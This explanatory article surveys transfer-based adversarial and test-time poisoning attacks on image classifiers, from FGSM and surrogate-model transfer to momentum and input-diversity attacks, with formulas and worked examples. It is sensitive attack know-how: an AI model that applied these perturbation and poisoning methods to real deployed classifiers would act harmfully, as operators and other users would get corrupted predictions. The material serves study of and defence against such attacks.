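# Transfer-based poisoning of image classifiers that adapt to their inputs

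## What it means to attack a classifier through its inputs

Transfer-based poisoning is an attack on image classifiers that keep adapting to the images they receive after deployment. Because the attacker cannot see inside the deployed classifier (the target model), they train their own classifier (a surrogate model) on similar data, use it to work out small changes to some images, and submit the changed images as any other user would. The target model adapts to them and then makes more mistakes on images that other people send. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) formulated the attack this way in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, combining research on attacks that carry over from one model to another with research on test-time adaptation (TTA), which updates a model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use.

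### From pixels to probabilities

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a probability for each of its classes. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training.

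The classifier computes the probabilities in two stages. The network first computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and a photograph gets logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the classifier predicts "cat".

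If the photograph has a label, cross-entropy measures how wrong the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Here it is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog, and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Training consists mostly of adjusting the weights to reduce this number, called a loss, over many labelled images.

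Shannon entropy measures something else, namely how spread out the probabilities are, whatever the truth may be:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy in the example is 0.83. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11, and three equal probabilities would give 1.10, the maximum for three classes.

A classifier in use receives photographs without labels, so it cannot compute its cross-entropy. It can always compute its entropy, though, and some adaptation methods work by lowering it. But low entropy doesn't mean the prediction is correct. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 has an entropy of 0.11 whether the picture shows a cat or a ship.

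### One step of the fast gradient sign method

Training a classifier involves computing how the loss changes as the weights change. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, can also compute this one with little computation.

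The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise they could replace the cat with a picture of a ship. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to any single pixel value. The largest such change is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. Common image formats store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8.

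Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest way to spend such a budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Where $x$ is the image, $y$ its label and $L$ the loss,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

In words: move every pixel value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

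Take a toy classifier with four pixels and two classes, "cat" and "not cat". It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the total $s$ into a probability. Let the weights be 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the image 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.5, so the probability of "cat" is 0.62 and, if the image does show a cat, the cross-entropy is 0.47. For this classifier the gradient is each weight times −(1 − 0.62). With a budget of 0.1 the step looks like this:

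| Pixel | Value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.76 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1 | +0.38 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −1.13 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −2 | +0.76 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

The new total is 0.6 − 0.7 + 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.3. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.85, and the classifier no longer predicts "cat". Pixel 3 has three times the gradient of pixel 2, but both move by the same amount because the budget applies to each pixel separately. Changing a less important pixel by less would not allow a larger change to a more important one.

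A change of 0.1 to each pixel is large. At 8/255, or about 0.03, the same step would shift the total by only 0.25, and the classifier would still predict "cat". But the toy classifier has only four pixels. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, if there are *n* pixel values and the weights have an average size of *m*, the step shifts the total by ε·*m*·*n*, which grows with the size of the image while the change to each pixel stays the same. If the toy classifier had 3,072 inputs and weights a hundredth as large, with an average size of 0.02, a step of 8/255 would shift the total by 1.9. With weights all of that size, random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.03, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

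For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. For a deep network it only approximates that change, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Many later attacks therefore take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. An attacker can also replace cross-entropy with any other quantity that has a gradient, such as entropy, which doesn't require a label.

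The budget only loosely approximates what a person would not notice. Cong and colleagues use 32/255 by default, which is an eighth of the full range, while 8/255 is a common choice elsewhere.

### Three attacks that look alike

Researchers studied such attacks before deep learning succeeded with images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004 work on spam filters, where a few well-chosen changes of wording got an email past a linear classifier. Changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it is called evasion, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion does not change the model, so the model's predictions on other users' images stay the same.

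In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, inserting or modifying some of the examples that the model will learn from. Training then produces a worse model, which errs even on inputs that the attacker never touched. The harm is much more widespread, but the attacker needs a way into the training data.

A model that adapts while in use opens up another possibility. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, start from the observation that a conventional classifier treats each image independently, whereas an adapting one often processes a whole batch and lets every image in it influence the model that makes the predictions. An attacker who supplies a few of the images can therefore disturb the predictions on the rest. If the update persists, they can disturb predictions on later images too. In symbols, let $B_a$ be the attacker's images, $B_b$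 everyone else's, and $\theta^*(B_a \cup B_b)$ the model after it has adapted to both. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{B_a} \; L\big(B_b;\, \theta^*(B_a \cup B_b)\big)$$

The loss is computed on $B_b$, but the attacker controls only $B_a$. The altered images and the misclassified images therefore belong to different people, whereas in evasion they are the same images. This also changes the purpose of the perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues leave the victims' images unchanged, so their main experiments require only that the attacker's images be valid. They add a budget (8/255, for example) for the case where someone inspects the uploads.

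Test-time poisoning is hard to classify in standard terms because an adapting model does some of its training during deployment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by whether they target the training stage or the deployment stage, and puts poisoning under training and evasion under deployment.

Wu and colleagues think poisoning an adapting model is easier to carry out than ordinary poisoning, because the attacker needs only unlabelled test images and no access to the training set. Cong and colleagues think it is harder to make work, for several reasons. An adapting model typically processes a poisoned example once, whereas ordinary training repeats it many times. Most adaptation methods update only part of the network. Other users' clean images arrive in the same stream and also affect the model. An attacker who sends too many images risks detection. I see no conflict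 between the two views if "easier" means easier to attempt.

 

Attackers also differ in their goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one chosen image misclassified, while in an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the error on everyone's images. Wu and colleagues study both types, and Cong and colleagues study only indiscriminate attacks. The natural measure for an indiscriminate attack is the benign error, which is the target model's error rate on images from users other than the attacker.

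### What the attacker knows

How alarming a result is depends heavily on what the experimenters let the attacker know. Biggio and Roli list the training data, the features that the model takes as input, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. For image classifiers the features are just the pixels, so that item drops out, and adapting models call for additions. Five items matter for comparing the studies:

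- **Weights.** With these the attacker can compute gradients on the target model itself. For an adapting model the *initial* weights and the *current* weights are separate matters. The initial ones may be a public download, but the current ones sit on the operator's servers and change with every update.
- **Architecture**, meaning the type and layout of the network.
- **Outputs.** The attacker may see full probabilities for the images they submit, only the predicted class, or nothing.
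- **Training data.** Few attackers would have the exact images, but many could collect similar ones. Biggio and Roli remark that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the classifier is for: if it tells animals apart, its training set contained pictures of animals.
- **Other users' inputs.** This hardly matters against a frozen model. Against an adapting one it lets the attacker tailor the poisoned images to the very photographs they will share a batch with.

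Three studies from 2023 and 2024 make quite different choices. In the most recent, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier assumptions may have exaggerated the danger.

| Study | Weights | Architecture | Outputs | Training data | Other users' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current | Yes | Yes, from the weights | No | Yes, in the same batch |
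| Cong and colleagues | No | No | No | Similar data | No |
| Su and colleagues | Initial only | Yes | Yes, for own images | No | No |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider could read the other images in a batch. Su and colleagues reply that users of a cloud service normally cannot see one another's queries, which seems right for most outsiders. Cong and colleagues assume that their attacker knows which adaptation method the target model uses, an assumption the table leaves out. They defend it by analogy with cryptography, where experts vet methods in public. The main attacks of Wu and colleagues do not require this knowledge.

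Seeing a model's outputs also helps an attacker less when the model adapts than when it is frozen. A common way to attack a model without access to its weights is to submit many slight variations of one image and estimate the gradient from the outputs. Su and colleagues point out that an adapting model changes with each query, so the outputs no longer all come from the same model.

Papers tend to describe what the attacker knows as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything relevant, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The white-box case is useful as an upper bound on the damage, even where nobody considers such an attacker realistic. Papers use the other two labels inconsistently. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the architecture but has neither the weights nor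 the training data, while Su and colleagues' has the initial weights. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a study of adaptation across many cooperating devices, uses the term for an attacker who can see neither the current weights nor other users' samples. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) call their attacker black-box, although it knows both the architecture and the training set, which is more than Biggio and Roli's grey-box attacker knows.

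Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that papers in the field use the term "black-box" for attacks that assume different levels of access and knowledge. They propose sorting attacks by how detailed the model's feedback is, whether the attacker can query the model interactively, and how much auxiliary data the attacker has and of what quality. After sorting attacks this way, they found that some reported as the best were weaker than others that relied on the same knowledge.

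### The benchmark datasets

Most of the experiments use small pictures. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so a classifier has only 500 training images per class. ImageNet is a much larger collection of full-sized photographs, and the usual classification task on it has 1,000 classes.

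Adaptation is meant to help when the images a classifier receives differ from its training images, so researchers need test sets that differ in a controlled way. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, making 75 versions in all. The paper also introduced CIFAR-10-C, and CIFAR-100-C follows the same pattern. A label such as "Fog-5" means fog at the highest severity.

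These corruptions are the same for every classifier, and no attacker chooses them. The benchmark measures average performance over them, whereas an adversarial test searches for the worst change within a budget against one particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the corrupted images. Test-time adaptation departs somewhat from that rule, since the model updates itself on those images, though without seeing the labels.

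Cong and colleagues use CINIC-10 to represent an attacker who can only collect data similar to the target model's training data. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size and sorted into the same ten classes. The added images are noisier and less neatly centred, and the deer class includes some cows and goats. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on the ImageNet part alone has the same classes as a target trained on CIFAR-10, but none of its training images.

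## Using one model to attack another, 2013 to 2017

An attacker without the target's weights can apply the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to a surrogate and hope that the change also works on the target. The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows when it does. That classifier had weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 and gave the cat photograph a total of 0.5. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has weights 2, 1, 2 and −3 and gives the same photograph a total of 0.6. An FGSM step of 0.1 on the surrogate lowers its total to −0.2. The two models' weights differ in sign only at pixel 2, so the step moves the other three pixels in the direction that lowers the target's total. The target's total falls to −0.1, and both models now predict "not cat".

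A surrogate with weights 3, −3, 1 and 1 is just as easy to fool, but it disagrees with the target about pixel 4, which counts twice as much as pixel 2 in the target. The same step takes this surrogate from 0.5 to −0.3 but takes the target only to 0.1, so the target still predicts "cat". A budget of 0.13 would have been just enough to fool both. Transfer depends on how far the two models agree and on how much change the attacker is allowed to make, and both factors recur in the experiments with real networks.

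### Discovery on handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that images altered to fool one network can also fool another. They tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. They split the training images into two halves and trained a small network of the same design on each. Then they searched for the smallest changes that would make the first network misclassify every test image, and showed the altered images to the second network.

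The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered ones and 2.4% of images with random noise of similar strength. When the researchers scaled the changes up from a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, its error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that strength. The attack transferred much better between networks that shared training data. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half of the data as the first, misclassified 26.2% of the images with the original changes and 98% of those with the scaled-up changes.

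High error rates in these experiments don't always indicate transfer. One heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the images altered to fool another linear classifier, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones.

### Training a surrogate on similar data

Those experiments already include one way to get a surrogate. The attacker collects and labels images like those the target classifies, trains a classifier on them, and uses it to compute the changes to the images that will be sent to the target. This takes labelled data and computing power but no contact with the target, so the operator sees nothing until the altered images arrive, and those look like ordinary inputs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, regard an attacker who cannot query the target as the most realistic case. Cong and colleagues later gave their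 poisoning attacker the same kind of surrogate.

The attacker gets no feedback and cannot tell whether the surrogate resembles the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes such an attacker as relying partly on luck.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often MNIST images altered to fool one model also fooled another. They divided 50,000 training images into five separate sets and trained a model on each set with each of five machine-learning techniques. At least 49% of the altered images transferred between deep networks, and more than 94% transferred between logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers.

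They also tested transfer between different techniques. Of the images altered against logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier in this study) misclassified 91%, and a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values, misclassified 87%. Deep networks were the hardest to fool with images altered against another model, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on the source model. A vote among five different models still misclassified up to 44% of altered images.

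The budgets in these digit experiments would be very large for photographs. For transfer between deep networks, the researchers used FGSM with a budget of 0.3, which lets each pixel change by up to about 77 of its 255 steps. But MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people have no trouble reading the altered digits at a budget of 0.25.

### Imitating the target's answers

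An attacker without a labelled dataset can use the target model to label images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted class for each image they submit. The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and trains a rough surrogate, which the paper calls a "substitute", on the target's labels for them. They then make a variant of each image by shifting its pixels in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, have the target label the variants, and retrain the surrogate on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds.

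The choice of variants matters because the aim is to learn where the target's decision boundaries lie, meaning the surfaces in image space where its predicted class changes. The researchers also tried submitting random noise, but surrogates trained on the target's responses learned nothing useful.

They tested the method on a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically and kept them hidden even from the customer. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images reached 81% accuracy, and the MetaMind model misclassified 84% of the images altered to fool that surrogate, again with a budget of 0.3. A surrogate that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67% accuracy, yet 79% of its altered images transferred. A surrogate evidently does not have to be a good classifier for its altered images to transfer. On traffic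 signs, too, images altered using the least accurate of three surrogates transferred about as well as those from the others, or better.

Using 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, the researchers also raised the error rate to 96% on a digit classifier trained through Amazon's service and to 89% on one trained through Google's. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, so the surrogate had the same form as the target. Google did not disclose its technique. In all three cases, the researchers attacked models they had set up for the purpose and trained on an easy task.

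Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, but the differences they measured are large enough to matter to an attacker. Across nine architectures, transfer ranged from 43% to 76%, and it was highest when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. The largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns and are standard in image classifiers.

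The two routes leave different traces:

| | Independent training | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data the attacker needs | A labelled set similar to the target's | A small unlabelled set |
| Answers from the target | None | Labels for hundreds or thousands of images |
| What the operator can see beforehand | Nothing | The queries, many of them visibly altered images |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the surrogate resembles the target | Whether the target answers enough queries, and consistently |

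Quotas and fees make a model harder to imitate, as do larger inputs and more complex targets. Papernot and colleagues argue that queries spread over several cooperating users would remain hard to detect, though they did not test any detector. The deployed models were frozen in 2016, so their answers were consistent, but inconsistent answers became a problem for later attempts to imitate a target that adapts.

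Imitation also exposed a weakness in some defences. In adversarial training, the defender adds attacked images to the training set. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way on changes of size 0.15, then attacked it with changes of size 0.3. Images altered using the model's own gradients produced an error rate of 10%, while images altered using a surrogate's gradients produced 39%. The training had made the model's gradients uninformative near the images without moving the decision boundary far enough, a failure known as gradient masking. Keeping a model's weights and gradients secret therefore protects it less than it seems to. Training against large enough changes did work in this test. When the model was trained on changes of size 0.3, the surrogate's images fooled it only 1.3% of the time.

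### Photographs, ensembles and chosen classes

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested attacks on ImageNet, which is harder than digits. They used five networks published in 2014 and 2015 (GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet) and chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they altered the photographs to cause any error in one network, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas a budget of 8/255 would allow at most 8.

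Steering the prediction to a particular wrong class was much harder. (Liu and colleagues call this a targeted attack, but in this report the term means getting one chosen image misclassified.) The network under attack predicted the chosen class every time, but the others predicted it for only 0% to 4% of the photographs, and larger changes didn't help.

To address this, they used an ensemble of surrogates. They averaged the probabilities of four networks, optimised a single change to each photograph against the average, and tested it on the fifth network. They reasoned that a change that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. The held-out network now gave the chosen class for 11% to 46% of the photographs, with slightly larger changes. When any wrong class counted as a success, it misclassified at least 94%, with smaller changes than before.

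When one of the three ResNets was held out, the chosen class transferred 38% to 46% of the time, but the ensemble always included the other two ResNets. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, neither of which had a closely related network in the ensemble. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture should probably expect a rate closer to the lower two.

Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one, partly because 999 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are wrong for a given image and only one is the chosen class. Liu and colleagues also mapped five networks' predictions on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient along one axis and a random direction along the other. The region where each network recognised the fish had nearly the same outline in all five, so a change that moves the image out of one network's region tends to move it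 out of the others. Farther out, the networks predicted different wrong classes. No network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 classes on its map, which helps explain why a single gradient step rarely reaches a class picked in advance.

Finally, the researchers submitted altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They did not train any model on its answers. Of the photographs altered with the ensemble to target a chosen class, 76% got labels unrelated to their content and 18% got labels close to the chosen class. With VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged these matches by eye.

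The networks used for these results are more than ten years old, and the percentages do not estimate how often an altered image would transfer to a current image classifier or vision-language model. Later attacks also achieved higher transfer rates from a single surrogate by adding momentum and random resizing.

### Why the changes carry over

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. That would make transfer puzzling, since two networks would have to share the same pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions. If a network behaves almost linearly, any large enough change that points even partly along the gradient will raise the loss. And if networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier,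 their gradients will point in similar directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the second claim by checking whether different models make the same mistake. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a plain linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, a radial basis function network, which responds only to images close to patterns it has learned and is therefore much less linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. The difference fits the linear account, but 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linearity does not explain every shared error.

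Liu and colleagues disputed the account for ImageNet because they found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular. This objection may be weaker than it looks, because gradients can be almost perpendicular and still align more than chance would produce. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values, roughly the input size of such networks, typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. A consistent cosine of 0.02 would be several times larger, though still close to zero.

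To test whether gradients agreed, Papernot and colleagues counted how often the surrogate's and target's gradients had the same sign at each pixel, and compared the counts with those expected if the signs were independent. They decisively rejected independence for every surrogate, and the agreement was concentrated in the middle of the image, where the digits are. But the test did not measure how useful this agreement was to an attacker. The surrogate with the lowest test score, 61,403, had the highest transfer rate, 76%, while the one with the highest score, 88,813, had a rate of 61%.

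*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies the size of the shared region by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes could each fool a model. Suppose each change must have at least a fraction α of the effect that a change of the same size along the gradient would have. In the linear approximation, the largest possible number of such perpendicular changes is 1/α², rounded down, as long as the image has at least that many pixel values. There are 4 if half the effect is enough, and 100 if a tenth is enough. An image close to a decision boundary can therefore be pushed across it in many perpendicular directions.

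On MNIST they found an average of 44 such directions for a simple fully connected network. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 25 shared dimensions. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. Transfer was weaker between two convolutional networks, which are closer to the classifiers people use for photographs. There they found an average of 15 directions, only about 2 of which fooled the second network, and random mixtures fooled it 63% of the time.

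They also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of two digit networks were. In the adversarial direction, an image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. Their attack could move an image up to 5 units. This accounts for what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they scaled up their changes. The smallest change that fools the first network often stops just short of the second boundary, and a somewhat larger one crosses both. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63 units, too little to stop the attack.

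Demontis and colleagues put the main factors into one expression. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, where ε is now the overall length of the change and not a limit per pixel, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{target}} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The middle term is the length of the target's gradient and reflects how sensitive the target is to any change at all. The cosine is the alignment between surrogate and target, and the attacker can influence it only through the choice of surrogate.

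Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss would change if the attacker had trained on another sample of the same data. A highly complex surrogate tends to have an irregular loss with many small peaks. The attack can find a peak that exists only in that surrogate, and then fail even against the same kind of model trained on different images. Simpler or more strongly regularised surrogates have smoother losses and usually transfer better. They tested these predictions on digits, faces and Android malware, using linear models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, and the results matched. They did not test networks or datasets on the scale of ImageNet.

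A more general explanation is that models trained on the same task learn the same features. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, different algorithms learn similar representations, and transfer would be impossible if they relied on distinct and robust features. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists a version of this explanation that separates robust from non-robust features, alongside the linear account and the measurements of adversarial regions. Non-robust features are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. If two models rely on the same non-robust feature, reversing it misleads both. This explanation is compatible with the geometric findings, since models that use the same features should have similar gradients and boundaries.

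But images altered to fool one model do not always fool another. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which images altered against a linear model did not fool a quadratic one, even though both models were accurate and vulnerable to direct attack. Liu and colleagues found a more ordinary example on their map of the anemone fish. The region where VGG-16 recognised the fish had a small hole that the other networks did not have, so an image altered just enough to fall into it would fool only VGG-16.

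Most of this research concerned evasion, but Demontis and colleagues also examined poisoning. A poisoning attacker must work out how the altered examples will change the model during training, which makes the gradients harder to compute. Transfer depended on the same three factors as in evasion. Poisoned examples did more damage when the target was sensitive to its inputs, when the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, and when the surrogate's loss was stable. The targets learned from the poisoned examples during ordinary supervised training, before deployment.

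## Momentum and random input changes in transfer attacks, 2017 to 2026

Iterative FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in 2016, replaces the single step of FGSM with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient before each. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and α is the step size,

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

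The clipping function changes any pixel value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest value within that limit.

More steps make the attack much better against the surrogate and worse against other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues measured both effects in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. Against their surrogate, a convolutional network called Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 72.3% with one step to 100% with ten. But it fell from 28.2% to 22.8% against Inception-v4, a later network in the same family, and from 25.3% to 16.2% against a 152-layer ResNet. The success rate against unseen models declined gradually as they increased the number of steps from one to ten.

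They compare this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A many-step attack similarly fits accidental details of one surrogate, such as the small hole in VGG-16's region on the anemone fish map. A single large step avoids fitting most of these details but often fails even on the surrogate.

If the problem is overfitting, methods that reduce overfitting in training might also help attacks transfer. Researchers tried two of them, momentum in 2017 and random changes to the input in 2018.

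### Adding up the gradients

In momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM), the attacker keeps a running sum of gradients and steps in the direction of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The sum $g$ starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. The method reduces to iterative FGSM when μ is 0 and weights all past gradients equally when μ is 1. The 2017 version sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation can never exceed the budget and clipping has no effect. Later versions need clipping because they take more or larger steps.

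The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by it gives every step the same weight in the sum. Dong and colleagues added this division because they noticed that the size of the gradient varies between steps. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the true class. That factor rises ninetyfold, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.9 at a probability of 0.1. Without normalisation, the gradients from the first steps, when the surrogate is still confident, would add little to the sum. Iterative FGSM doesn't have this problem because it uses only the sign of the current gradient.

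Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.03, and the attacker takes three steps of 0.01 with a decay factor of 1. The gradients below are made up, but each stands for the gradient at the image the attack has reached by that step.

| Step | Gradient, no momentum | Total change, no momentum | Gradient, momentum | Running sum | Total change, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.01, 0.01) |
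| 2 | (6, −2) | (0.02, 0.00) | (6, −2) | (1.35, 0.15) | (0.02, 0.02) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (0.03, 0.01) | (3, 1) | (2.10, 0.40) | (0.03, 0.03) |

The first step is the same with or without momentum. At the second, the gradient for pixel 2 turns negative, and iterative FGSM moves that pixel back to where it started. With momentum, the attacker normalises the gradient by dividing it by 8 to get (0.75, −0.25), then adds (0.60, 0.40) from the first step. The sum for pixel 2 is still positive, so the pixel keeps rising. Without the normalisation, the sum would have been (6.6, −1.6), and pixel 2 would have moved back.

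Momentum helps if the reversal is peculiar to the surrogate and the target's loss rises with both pixels, because it has then moved pixel 2 three times as far in the useful direction. If the target's loss also reverses there, momentum has moved the pixel past the best point. The method is based on the assumption that directions that persist over several steps are more likely to be shared by both models.

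On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the attack's success rate against Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and against the ResNet from 16.2% to 35.6%. The attack still succeeded against the surrogate every time. Its success rate against unseen models also stayed high as the number of steps grew. Decay factors near 1 worked best, out of a range from 0 to 2.

Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive changes point in more similar directions with momentum, and suggest that this helps the attack escape holes specific to one model. They also mention a simpler explanation, that an image that keeps moving the same way changes more overall within the same per-pixel limit. In the example, pixel 2 ends at 0.03 instead of 0.01. Momentum also helped when they limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. That doesn't rule out the simpler explanation,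 because a path that doubles back ends short of that limit too.

They also improved on the ensembles of Liu and colleagues by averaging the surrogates' logits instead of their probabilities. In attacks that used three surrogates and momentum, this change raised the success rate against an unseen Inception-v3 from 83.3% to 87.9%. The method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

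*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes an attack that uses Nesterov's variant of momentum. Like the 2017 paper, it attributes better transfer to a steadier update direction.

### Random resizing and padding

Data augmentation, a common remedy for overfitting, trains a network on randomly altered copies of its training images. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They also knew that simple transformations such as resizing can make an adversarial example harmless, and that defenders had started to use them this way. An adversarial change that still works after such a transformation should depend less on the exact surrogate.

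Their networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels. At each attack step, with probability *p*, they resize a copy of the current image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels, place it at a random position in a 330-pixel square, and fill the rest with zeros. The surrogate classifies this copy, and backpropagation through the padding and resizing gives the gradient for the original pixels. Otherwise they use the current image as it is. If $T(x_t; p)$ is the possibly transformed copy, the direction becomes

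$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(T(x_t; p), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(T(x_t; p), y) \rVert_1}$$

With μ = 0 the attack is DI-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it combines input diversification with momentum. The attacker uses the transformed copies only to compute gradients and submits the image at its original size and position.

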